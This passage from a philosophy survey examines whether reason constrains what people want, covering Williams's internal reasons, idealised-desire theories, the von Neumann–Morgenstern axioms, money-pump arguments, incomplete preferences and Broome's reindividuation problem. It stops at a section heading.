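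The weakest point in the argument is step 5. Like Sinhababu, Williams assumed that deliberation can produce a motivation only from an earlier one, which rationalists such as Nagel deny. John McDowell also challenged step 4, arguing that a good upbringing or a conversion might bring someone to see a matter correctly even if he could not have reached that view by deliberating from where he started.

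Scanlon answers the charge of bluff by arguing that externalists need not call Owen irrational. He keeps that word for people who fail to respond to their own judgments about reasons. Someone who cannot see a reason may be making a different kind of mistake, like a person who overlooks good evidence. This seems right, and it removes much of the force of Williams's complaint. But it does not show that Owen is overlooking a reason, and most externalists would probably agree that family pride is a poor reason to become a soldier.

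The British philosopher Derek Parfit used more persuasive examples. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that what agony is like gives everyone a reason to avoid future agony, including someone who would not want to avoid it even after ideal deliberation. He had earlier written in *Reasons and Persons* that it is irrational to want something "that is in no respect worth desiring". In *Irrational Desires* (1991), Hubin calls this a bald assertion. He accepts that things can be desirable by moral, aesthetic or prudential standards, but points out that for any consistent set of desires, one can construct a standard that endorses it. Parfit therefore has to show that reason requires everyone to accept one particular standard.

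Like Hume, Hubin thinks that nobody can give a reason for wanting something for its own sake, not even for wanting to avoid pain. Parfit would say that how pain feels is a reason to want to avoid it. Neither can prove his starting point to the other. Parfit's is hard to give up when the example is agony, while Hubin's is easier to accept for tastes and hobbies, where a person's liking something seems to be all the reason she needs.

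### What a better-informed self would want

Many philosophers have tried to avoid external reasons while still allowing that people can be wrong about their ends. They appeal to what a person *would* want if she were better informed and her desires were coherent. Smith (2009), in *Internal Reasons*, defends such a theory, on which an act is desirable for someone if she would desire it were she fully rational. Smith (2004) similarly reads Williams as basing reasons on an agent's idealised desires.

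These theories have to say whether the idealised person is considering her own situation or the actual person's. A woman who would get more pleasure in the long run from an apple may find the chocolate beside it so tempting that resisting it takes a painful effort of will. Her ideal counterpart would simply eat the apple. Smith thinks we should treat the counterpart as an adviser rather than a model to copy, and ask what she would want the actual woman to do, given the temptation. If the effort would hurt too much, the counterpart might want her to have the chocolate.

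The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. By this test, a desire is rational if the person would still have it after repeatedly and vividly imagining all the relevant information. Wanting children would therefore be irrational for someone who would stop wanting them after vividly imagining dirty nappies and sleepless nights.

Hubin objects that a desire may fail the test for the wrong reasons. A man wants tripe for dinner, but he would lose the desire if he kept picturing where tripe comes from. Mere squeamishness does not seem to give him a reason to order something else. Similarly, a woman might no longer want to spend her life with someone if she knew every thought he has ever had. She will never have that knowledge, so it is hard to see why this should count against staying with him. Vivid awareness of the facts could even cause an electrochemical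 change in the brain that destroyed a desire without any reasoning. Hubin concludes that what matters is whether a desire *should* survive the facts.

This is a strong objection to Brandt. Defenders of idealisation can reply that only changes produced by good reasoning count, but then they need an account of good reasoning about ends, which Brandt's test was meant to supply.

Different ways of idealising the same person may also give different answers. Suppose a young doctor has to imagine fully both working in a field hospital and bringing up children. If she imagines the hospital first, she may come to see family life as a distraction. If she imagines family life first, the hospital may seem like a job that somebody else could do. She has the same information in both cases but may have different ends.

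Letting the doctor choose the procedure herself may not settle the question, because she may be torn about that too, or choose badly. Asking which procedure she would choose after idealisation is circular, because almost any procedure could lead her to approve of that same procedure. Williams can accept this, since he expected reasons to be indeterminate. But it is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a person's idealised desires will give a single correct answer about what she should want, unless all reasonable procedures produce the same result.

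### Smith's claim that rational agents would converge

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith held that people have normative reasons only if all possible fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, whatever they wanted to begin with. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident, and Smith thought that desires people have by accident cannot justify anything.

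Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, examines what this would involve. Rational people will surely go on disagreeing about ice cream. Smith allowed for this by treating tastes as part of a person's circumstances, so that someone who likes beer can agree that she would have a reason to go to a bar with good wine if she liked wine. But people do not treat all their preferences this way. The philosopher Allan Gibbard observed that he would be willing to eat spinach if he came to like it, but wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Convergence therefore requires all rational agents to agree about which preferences are tastes, like the first, and which are ideals, like the second. They must also have the same ideals, including personal ones that nobody thinks everyone must share, such as always dressing well.

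Sobel also doubts that reasons depend on convergence. If they did, and rational agents turned out to disagree, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain or to choose a flavour she likes over one that disgusts her, which is very hard to believe.

Smith predicted that agents would converge, citing as evidence that moral argument has often brought people to agree. Sobel replies that much of this agreement resulted from force, religious authority or factual mistakes, or occurred among people who already shared a moral vocabulary. Smith needed cases in which good arguments brought radically different cultures to agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Joyce rejected the prediction outright, arguing that what someone wants at the end of the process depends on what she wanted at the start.

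Smith now concedes that his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's premises and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. To say which of them reasoned from credible premises, we would already have to know what is desirable, but we were supposed to learn that from convergence.

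Smith now argues from what an agent is. He says that "agent", like "parasite", names a kind that itself sets a standard for better and worse members. The best agents do what they have most reason to do, and do so robustly, meaning they would still do it in different circumstances. On a Humean account, even ideal agents' success is fragile, because their present desires may conflict with their later ones and other people may get in their way. Smith therefore prefers an account on which ideal agents live among other ideal agents and all have two strong desires. They want everyone to be able to learn how to satisfy their desires and to act on what they learn, and they want not to interfere when others do so. On this account, someone who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism, whatever else she wants.

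One agent's restraint mostly protects other people. If my neighbours desire not to interfere with me, my success is more secure, so I have a reason to hope that they do. This does not yet give me a reason to have the desire myself, and a powerful person surrounded by considerate people might do very well without it. Smith avoids this case by requiring that ideal agents live only among ideal agents, but this changes the agent's surroundings and not her capacities. The argument improves on an appeal to the history of moral debate, but it does not show that every rational agent would come to have these desires.

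If it did succeed, Williams's view would hardly be an obstacle. Smith pointed out in 1988 that a rationalist can accept that beliefs never produce desires by themselves and still hold that every fully rational creature wants to help satisfy everyone's desires. A fully rational agent's S would then already contain that desire, so her reasons to help others would be internal.

### Schroeder's attempt to derive shared reasons

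The American philosopher Mark Schroeder tried to show that people can share reasons without sharing desires. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), he proposed that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the fact helps explain why doing it would promote something she desires. If there will be dancing at a party, that is a reason to go for Ronnie, who loves dancing, but not for Bradley, who can't stand it. Unlike Williams, Schroeder did not require that Ronnie be able to reach this conclusion by deliberating from what he wants.

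Schroeder thought that some facts are reasons for everybody, because acting on them would promote almost any desire. In the easiest case, everyone has some reason to have accurate beliefs, because they tend to help people get whatever they want. He hoped to explain moral reasons in the same way. A person who gave up one desire would still have the reason, because her other desires would support it. She also wouldn't have to think about her own desires when she helped a stranger. The stranger's need would be her reason, and her desires would only explain why it was a reason for her.

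To make this work, Schroeder had to accept that even very weak links between actions and desires generate reasons, so that you have a reason to eat your car because it contains iron you need. He replied that this reason has almost no weight, and that people tend to say there is "no reason" to do something when they mean no reason worth mentioning. He also denied that a reason's weight depends on the strength of the desire behind it. If it did, someone who cared only slightly about everything that helping would promote would have only a weak reason to help.

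This is probably the best Humean explanation of how moral reasons could apply to everyone, but it is more convincing for knowledge than for morality. Someone might want only things that a stranger's suffering does not affect, or might want the stranger to suffer. Even if helping would promote some other desire of his, it seems odd that he has a reason to help only because of that desire. Since the reason's weight does not come from his desires, Schroeder also needs an independent account of how much weight people should give it, and rationalists think this is where there are requirements that come from reason itself.

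Deliberation can lead people to revise any of their ends, though not all of them at once. Owen might someday want to be a soldier, and the retired woman might come to care more about a choir than about anything she had planned. But each change starts from something the person already cares about or is disposed to value, and someone with a very different S could reason just as carefully and end up wanting something else. These differences in starting point would not matter in the end if all fully rational agents would converge, but so far nobody has shown that they would.

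## What decision theory requires of preferences

Decision theorists ask how Owen Wingrave's preferences have to fit together, whatever they are, rather than whether he should want to be a soldier. The standard answer is a set of four axioms, and many philosophers and economists think that anyone who breaks one of them is irrational. If they are right, reason limits what people can rationally want, at least in combination. But writers use "preference" to mean two different things.

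### Choices and mental rankings

Many economists infer people's preferences from their choices. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a consumer buys three apples and four oranges when she could have bought five apples and two oranges for the same money. Economists who follow Paul Samuelson's *revealed preference* approach conclude that she prefers the bundle she bought. For them, a utility function is any assignment of numbers that gives preferred bundles higher numbers, and it does not measure a feeling.

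The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks a preference is a state of mind in which someone compares options in light of everything she considers relevant. On this view, preferences explain choices only together with beliefs. Williams's man who mixes petrol with tonic, thinking it is gin, chooses the petrol but doesn't prefer it to gin. An economist could reply that he chose what he took to be gin, but that reply relies on a belief that nobody can observe in the choice.

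In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) suggests that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. It can hardly be a ranking that someone has already made, since nobody has compared every possible pair of options. Similarly, a pocket calculator does not store the sum of every pair of numbers, but has a procedure for working out any sum when someone needs it.

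If preferences are just choices, a smoker who reaches for a cigarette prefers smoking. Preference then follows motivation by definition, and nobody can act against their own preferences. If preferences are mental rankings, the smoker can rank an evening without cigarettes higher and still light up because the craving is stronger.

Neither kind of preference is the same as a value. The miser and the careful saver can make the same choices while having different terminal values, and a smoker can prefer a habit she thinks is bad. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what motivates them.

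### The four axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their theorem about preferences in 1944. It concerns *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Write *X* ≽ *Y* if an agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, *X* ≻ *Y* if she strictly prefers *X*, and *X* ∼ *Y* if she is indifferent. Write *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* for a lottery that gives *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the axioms as follows:

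- *Completeness:* She can compare any two lotteries. For all *X* and *Y*, *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X*.
- *Transitivity:* If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z*.
- *Independence:* Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change which one she prefers. If *X* ≻ *Y* and 0 < *p* < 1, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z*.
- *Continuity:* No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. If *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Z*.

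Independence is easy to violate. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into both, so independence requires her to prefer the two-in-three chance of $1 million. Many people find both of her preferences sensible, which is one reason to doubt the axiom.

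The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that, for all lotteries *X* and *Y*:

*X* ≽ *Y* if and only if Σ *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *p*<sub>Y</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*)

Here *p*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) is the probability that *X* leads to outcome *o*, and each sum is the lottery's *expected utility*. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof, so the mathematics is not in dispute.

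### A nurse and an enemy

Suppose a seriously ill man will either recover completely (*A*), live but lose a leg (*B*), or die (*C*). A nurse prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*. She is indifferent between *B* for certain and an operation with a 0.7 chance of *A* and a 0.3 chance of *C*.

We can set her utility for the best outcome at 1 and for the worst at 0. The operation then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since she is indifferent between the operation and *B*, the utility of *B* is also 0.7.

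The same method works for more complicated lotteries. Suppose one treatment gives equal chances of *A* and *B*. The axioms let us replace *B* with the operation, which she likes equally well. This leaves a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of *A* and a 0.15 chance of *C*, so the treatment's expected utility is 0.85. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in an equivalent lottery between the best and worst outcomes.

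The man also has an enemy, whose utilities for *A*, *B* and *C* are 0, 0.3 and 1. The enemy is also indifferent between *B* and the operation, because 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If a better surgeon raised the chance of recovery to 0.8, the nurse would prefer the operation, since 0.8 is more than 0.7. The enemy would prefer the lost leg, because the operation's expected utility for him would then be only 0.2.

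Like the nurse, the enemy satisfies every axiom. He compares all the options, ranks them without cycles and responds consistently to risk, so the theorem gives no reason to favour her preferences over his.

If *u* represents the nurse's preferences, so does any function *v* = *au* + *b* in which *a* is positive, and no other function does. Mathematicians call this *uniqueness up to positive affine transformation*. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 5, her utilities become 15, 12 and 5, and she is still indifferent, because 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is the same kind of transformation.

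Any numbers in the right order would be enough to record how she ranks the three outcomes, as *Utility Engineering* (2025) notes. But squaring her utilities to get 1, 0.49 and 0 keeps the order and still misrepresents her attitude to the operation, which would then have a higher expected utility than *B*.

The difference in utility between *B* and *C* is 7/3 times the difference between *A* and *B* however we choose *a* and *b*, so this comparison is meaningful. Saying that *A* has twice as much utility as something else is not, because changing *b* would change that ratio. The numbers also do not show whether the nurse cares about the man's life more than his enemy cares about his death.

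We cannot turn the nurse's utilities into the enemy's by a permitted change, because his are 1 minus hers and *a* would have to be −1. But someone with the enemy's utilities who tried to *minimise* expected utility would make exactly the nurse's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann on this problem. Even if we favour simple explanations, behaviour alone cannot rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. To rule that out, we have to assume something about what is going on in their minds.

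### Why utility cannot justify a preference

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, preferences explain utilities, so it is a mistake to say, as people sometimes do, that an agent should choose an option *because* it has more expected utility. Recovery has a utility of 1 for the nurse because she prefers it to the other outcomes. If someone asked her why she prefers it, "because it has a utility of 1" would only repeat that she does. Mill, by contrast, used "utility" to mean happiness, which could at least be a reason for wanting something.

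Utility functions are still useful. If the nurse has told us how she ranks a few simple lotteries, we can calculate how she must rank many others to be consistent. She might discover this way that two of her preferences conflict. But the calculation can only derive preferences from ones she already has.

The numbers don't even show why the nurse ranks the lotteries as she does. The same 0.7 could result from how she sees life with one leg or simply from a dislike of gambling with lives.

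The theorem is not evidence for Humeanism, although Humeans sometimes find this picture appealing because it treats all consistent preferences alike. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. A rationalist can agree, accept all four axioms as coherence requirements, and add a further requirement that the enemy violates.

The theorem shows only what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, not that anyone ought to obey them. Defenders of the axioms therefore need a separate argument. In the best-known arguments, they try to show that people who break the axioms will defeat their own purposes.

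### The dean and the three contracts

Gustafsson opens his book with an example from 1955. A new professor has to choose among three contracts:

- *A*: full professor at $5,000
- *B*: associate professor at $5,500
- *C*: assistant professor at $6,000

He prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, because each time the extra prestige matters more to him than $500. But he prefers *C* to *A*, because $1,000 is a lot of money. No utility function can represent these preferences, since it would have to satisfy *u*(*A*) > *u*(*B*) > *u*(*C*) > *u*(*A*).

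The professor starts with *A*. The dean hints that for $20 he could have *C* instead, and he pays. He then pays $20 to swap *C* for *B* and another $20 to swap *B* for *A*. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer the same trades again. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The idea is that preferences are irrational if they would lead an otherwise rational agent to pay for something he could have kept for free, even though he knew in advance what offers he would face.

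The condition about knowing in advance matters, because people can lose money to someone better informed without being irrational. It also creates a problem for the simple version of the argument. Suppose the dean charges only for the last swap, and the professor knows the whole plan. He can reason backwards:

1. At the last step, he would pay to swap *B* for *A*.
2. So if he accepts *B* at the second step, he will end up with *A* minus $20. He prefers *C* to that, so he will refuse *B* and keep *C*.
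3. So if he accepts *C* at the first step, he will end up with *C*. He prefers *C* to *A*, so he accepts.

He finishes with *C*, and the dean gets nothing. The professor's preferences are still cyclic, but a little foresight has protected him.

Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a version that works against people with foresight in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. This time the dean asks for payment at the start. The professor holds *A* and can pay $20 to keep it and end the conversation. If he refuses, the dean will offer to swap it for *B*, and if he refuses that too, for *C*.

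If the professor reached the last offer, he would take *C*, since he prefers it to *A*. So when the dean offers *B*, refusing it would leave him with *C*, and he would take *B*. At the start, then, he is choosing between *A* minus $20 and *B*. He pays if having *A* rather than *B* is worth more than $20 to him. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept *A* without paying.

An earlier scheme with repeated offers also worked against an agent with foresight, but only if he predicted that he would choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. It is not obvious why he should trust himself at that point. In the new scheme, an agent who reasons backward concludes at every step that he should take the option that ends the dealings. The argument therefore needs only the weaker assumption that he trusts his rationality at points he could reach without any irrational choice.

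The professor might object that paying was the best he could do, since he knew he would not refuse later. Gustafsson agrees that paying was rational given the professor's preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves, because they are why the professor cannot count on himself to refuse.

Another escape is to be resolute, that is, to decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to it. For this the professor has to turn down *C* at the end, when *A* is the only alternative and he likes *C* better. Gustafsson thinks that only the options still open to someone should matter to his choice, a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*. If he is right, a plan made earlier is no reason to pick the option the professor likes less. (The professor might also count "*A* when I could have had it for free" as a separate outcome, but unrestricted redescription of this kind would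 excuse any choices at all.)

Gustafsson offers money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. A person who violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small, but she gets something in return.

### Whether every pair of options has a ranking

Most of the current dispute is about completeness. The mathematician Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and wrote that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes him to support dropping it.

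Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A woman may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of money would make her prefer that pile. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has a *preferential gap*, meaning that she likes neither the egg at least as much as the album nor the album at least as much as the egg.

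Having to choose between two options does not give an agent a preference between them, because she can choose arbitrarily. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this point about data for training AI systems. Researchers ask people which of two answers they prefer and do not let them reply that the two are incomparable, so the data look complete even if the people's preferences are not. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify the exact conditions under which adding a small improvement reveals a gap in preferences. They argue that such tests need not show any obstacle to rational choice.

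Mathematicians can represent incomplete preferences with a family of utility functions instead of a single one, as the 2026 work does. In the simplest version, an agent prefers one option to another if and only if every function in the family ranks it higher. Suppose the woman has two functions. One gives the egg 10 and the album 8, and the other gives the egg 8 and the album 10. If a dollar adds 0.1 on both, the egg with a dollar gets 10.1 and 8.1. The first function still ranks it above the album and the second still ranks it below, so she prefers neither. She does prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, because both functions rank it higher.

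An agent with gaps in her preferences can also lose money. If the woman owns the egg, she may swap it for the album, and then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. Her preferences allow both swaps but require neither, so she can avoid the loss by refusing either one.

To avoid even the chance of a loss, Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than one she turned down earlier. Under this policy, the woman keeps the album after giving up the egg. He argues that if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, the policy never makes her act against a preference. Because she has foresight, she will not enter a situation in which every available option is worse than something she is giving up, so she will always have a permitted option. That option cannot be worse than a forbidden one, because transitivity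 would then make it forbidden too.

Gustafsson had already constructed a more elaborate scheme that is supposed to force the loss. The woman owns the egg and knows that she will get up to four offers, each only if she refuses the one before:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all of them, she keeps the egg for free. At the fourth offer she could accept or refuse, because she has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1. So if she refuses the third offer, she might end up with the album minus $1, which is worse than getting the album now. She cannot end up with anything she prefers to the album. Gustafsson concludes that she has to accept the third offer as a precaution.

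The second offer is then a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album. There is a gap between these too, so she might pay the $2. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with something worse than the egg minus $1, and cannot leave her with anything she prefers to it. By the same reasoning, she pays $1 at the start.

The argument depends on the precaution. The danger at the third offer is that she will later choose the album minus $1, but that choice is up to her. Under Thornley's policy she would refuse it, because she has already turned down the free album. Gustafsson replies that the free album is no longer available by then, so by decision-tree separability it should not affect her choice. He also thinks the precaution applies even if she is certain how she would choose.

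This is hard to believe. A resolute professor has to refuse a contract he prefers, but the woman only has to keep an egg that she likes no less than the alternative. Separability may show that she would be rationally permitted to choose the album minus $1 at that stage, but it doesn't show that she is likely to, and an option she knows she won't take is not much of a danger. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cyclic preferences.

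If completeness fails, most of the other arguments lose a premise. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, although his argument against the professor's strict cycle does not. He had argued earlier, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the usual money pump for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete.

Thornley mainly criticises a common argument in AI safety, which holds that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who does not maximise expected utility will follow strategies that are worse for it than other available ones. Since advanced AI systems would avoid such strategies, the argument goes, they must be expected utility maximisers. Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses or exploitation, and money-pump arguments depend on assumptions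 that may be false.

In *Why not subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell defend completeness differently, claiming that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them by making commitments in advance. Suppose a system works like a committee in which every member can veto a swap. If it holds the album, one member will veto a swap for the egg, and the system may miss a later chance to swap the egg for the album plus a dollar. The members would do better to agree on a joint plan beforehand. Thornley answers that only a short-sighted veto rule has this problem, and that incomplete preferences are compatible with other rules. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports him with theorems showing that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses.

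People with preferential gaps may still face rational requirements, though. Francis and Gustafsson consider someone with a gap between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which would be more fulfilling. An extra dollar of salary does not close it. She has to choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

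However the coin lands, she will not prefer the sweetened gamble's result to the plain one's, which suggests that she may rationally have no preference between the gambles. But both give her the same chances of each career, and the sweetened one always adds a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she has to prefer the sweetened gamble, because the two are equal in fulfilment overall and it is better financially. This seems right, and it shows that giving up completeness still leaves some constraints on how people weigh risks.

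### What an agent has to care about

The dean's scheme works only if the professor cares about money. Gustafsson notes in a footnote that freely losing money is not irrational for someone who does not prefer having more of it. The scheme could instead use something else the agent cares about, such as time or comfort, but it must be something he would rather not lose and would give up at least a little of to get a contract he prefers. The argument therefore starts from the agent's own preferences and does not supply a goal.

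Some writers on AI have asked why even an agent who cares about money should want to become coherent. Suppose a woman values an apple at exactly $1 when she sells and exactly $2 when she buys. She sells an apple for $1, buys it back for $2, and is a dollar poorer. By her own valuation, each trade was fair. If $1 and $2 are both worth one apple to her, they are in a sense worth the same, and she has lost nothing. Yet she prefers $2 to $1 when she compares them directly. Why should she correct her view of apples rather than her view of dollars?

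A defender of money pumps can reply that the direct comparison is easier to trust. Having an apple and a dollar is better in one respect than having only the apple, and worse in none. Valuing an apple in dollars requires weighing different things against each other, which people often do badly. This reply is sensible for people who can make mistakes about their own preferences. It has less force against an agent that has nothing but its incoherent valuations, because we cannot say that some of them are mistakes about what it really wants.

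Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, offers a more modest defence of orthodox decision theory. She argues that its core requirements can be justified only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and in different situations, so they are not general requirements of instrumental rationality. On this account, the case for coherence depends on a desire, though one that most people probably have to some degree, since it is hard to carry out a plan if one's preferences keep conflicting.

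Money pumps also do not show which preference to change. The professor can break his cycle by reversing any one of his three preferences. If he decides that an extra $1,000 is not worth the loss of rank, he will put the full professorship first. If he decides that $500 is worth giving up the full professorship but not worth dropping from associate to assistant, he will put the associate professorship first. If he decides that only the drop from associate to assistant is worth $500, he will put the assistant professorship first. Any of these changes would protect him from the dean, so he has to choose among them by thinking about rank and pay.

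## Whether consistency can rule out any preferences at all

Many Humeans think reason can criticise how preferences fit together but not what anyone prefers, so they would let the dean's professor decide for himself which preference to change. Broome argued in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that this position is unstable.

He defined a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even Hume's example of preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. An *extreme Humean* says no more than that. A *moderate Humean* adds that a person cannot rationally hold certain preferences together, even if each is acceptable by itself. She accepts two kinds of constraint. One connects means and ends. If a woman would rather be in Edinburgh than in Glasgow, and doesn't care which train she sits on, it is irrational for her to prefer the Glasgow train. The other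 is consistency, and transitivity is the simplest example.

### Maurice's holidays

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who faces three choices:

| The choice | Maurice prefers | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Visiting cities bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

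He prefers home (*H*) to Rome (*R*), Rome to mountaineering (*M*), and mountaineering to home, which gives the cycle *H* ≻ *R* ≻ *M* ≻ *H*. Going to Rome would also let him avoid mountaineering, but he considers that choice cultured rather than cowardly.

Maurice can deny that his preferences are cyclic, because "home" covers two outcomes that he sees as different. Let *H*<sub>R</sub> be staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and *H*<sub>M</sub> staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. His preferences are then

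*H*<sub>R</sub> ≻ *R* ≻ *M* ≻ *H*<sub>M</sub>

The preferences no longer form a cycle, because the outcome at the top is now different from the one at the bottom. Philosophers call this *reindividuation*, which means changing which outcomes count as the same.

Sometimes it is plainly right to remove a cycle by describing the outcomes in more detail, though this may look like a trick. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a host lets her guest choose between two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but between a big apple and a small one, he politely takes the small one. If we describe the outcomes only by what he eats, his preferences form a cycle. But taking the big apple and leaving his host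 a small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving her an orange, at least for someone who cares about manners. A rule against counting this difference would class a sensible guest as irrational.

### Herb's shares

But anyone can defend their preferences as Maurice did. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) imagines an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. These preferences seem cyclic. However, Herb hates buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, but likes buying it when the alternative is Renault. If we treat buying Fiat over Renault (*F*<sub>R</sub>) and buying Fiat over Volkswagen (*F*<sub>V</sub>) as different outcomes, his preferences become *F*<sub>R</sub> ≻ *R* ≻ *V* ≻ *F*<sub>V</sub>, which are transitive, like Maurice's.

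The same argument works for any options. Suppose we describe each option partly by what the agent rejected to get it. Three options then become six outcomes, two for each option, and each outcome appears in only one pairwise choice. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, as *A* ≻ *B* and *B* ≻ *C* share *B*. No two of these pairwise choices share an outcome, so no combination of them could violate transitivity. Even the professor's choices would not violate it, because he could distinguish the full professorship he took over an associate post from the one he turned down for an assistant post.

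The other axioms have the same problem. Gustafsson's gambler, who violated independence, could say that getting nothing after refusing a certain million is worse than getting nothing when she might have got nothing anyway. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss a similar defence of the preferences in a well-known case from the economist Maurice Allais. They quote Howard Raiffa's complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Amos Tversky's warning that without limits on redescription "the theory becomes empty". They also object that such defences often stop too early. If the gambler is prone to regret, she may also regret taking the safe million when she learns that the gamble would have won. Whether regret explains both her preferences then depends on the relative strength of these regrets.

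### Broome's two remedies

Broome saw two ways to keep transitivity from becoming empty:

- *The principle of individuation:* Two outcomes are distinct exactly when some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise they are a single outcome.
- *The requirement of indifference:* People may describe outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between two outcomes that do not differ in a way that makes a preference rational.

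Suppose what Herb turned down gives him no good reason to prefer one purchase of Fiat shares to another. The principle of individuation then treats *F*<sub>R</sub> and *F*<sub>V</sub> as a single outcome, and his original cycle returns. The requirement of indifference allows them to be two outcomes but requires him to rank them equally. Since *F*<sub>R</sub> ≻ *R* ≻ *V* ≻ *F*<sub>V</sub>, transitivity requires him to prefer *F*<sub>R</sub> to *F*<sub>V</sub>, so he cannot satisfy both transitivity and the requirement of indifference.

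Broome regarded these as essentially one condition. He used the term *justifier* for a difference that makes a preference rational, and tied justifiers to what makes an outcome better or worse. If it is cowardly to stay at home rather than climb a mountain, Maurice has a justifier and his preferences are rational.

Both remedies imply that Herb's preference for *F*<sub>R</sub> over *F*<sub>V</sub> is irrational, whatever else he prefers. The requirement of indifference clearly implies this. The principle of individuation does too, because nobody can apply it without first deciding which preferences would be rational, even though it seems to concern only descriptions. A Humean cannot accept either remedy, because she denies that any single preference is irrational. Broome argued that if she rejects both, she has to allow every pattern of *practical* preferences, meaning preferences among options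 that someone could actually have to choose between. She must therefore either become an extreme Humean or give up Humeanism.

His own solution needs an account of what counts as a justifier, which is hard to give. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains. Maurice goes on the trip because he would feel silly watching the documentary after turning down a chance to see real mountains, not because of cowardice. Perhaps feeling silly makes the evening at home worse, but then it is unclear why Herb's hatred of certain pairings doesn't make his purchase worse. Filipović thinks we cannot tell whether the outcome's value has changed until we know whether Maurice may rationally treat the outcome as different, but the account of value was supposed to settle that question.

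This is a difficulty for anyone who wants a general rule, but it doesn't help the moderate Humean much, since she also wants to criticise some cycles and excuse others.

### Dreier's question

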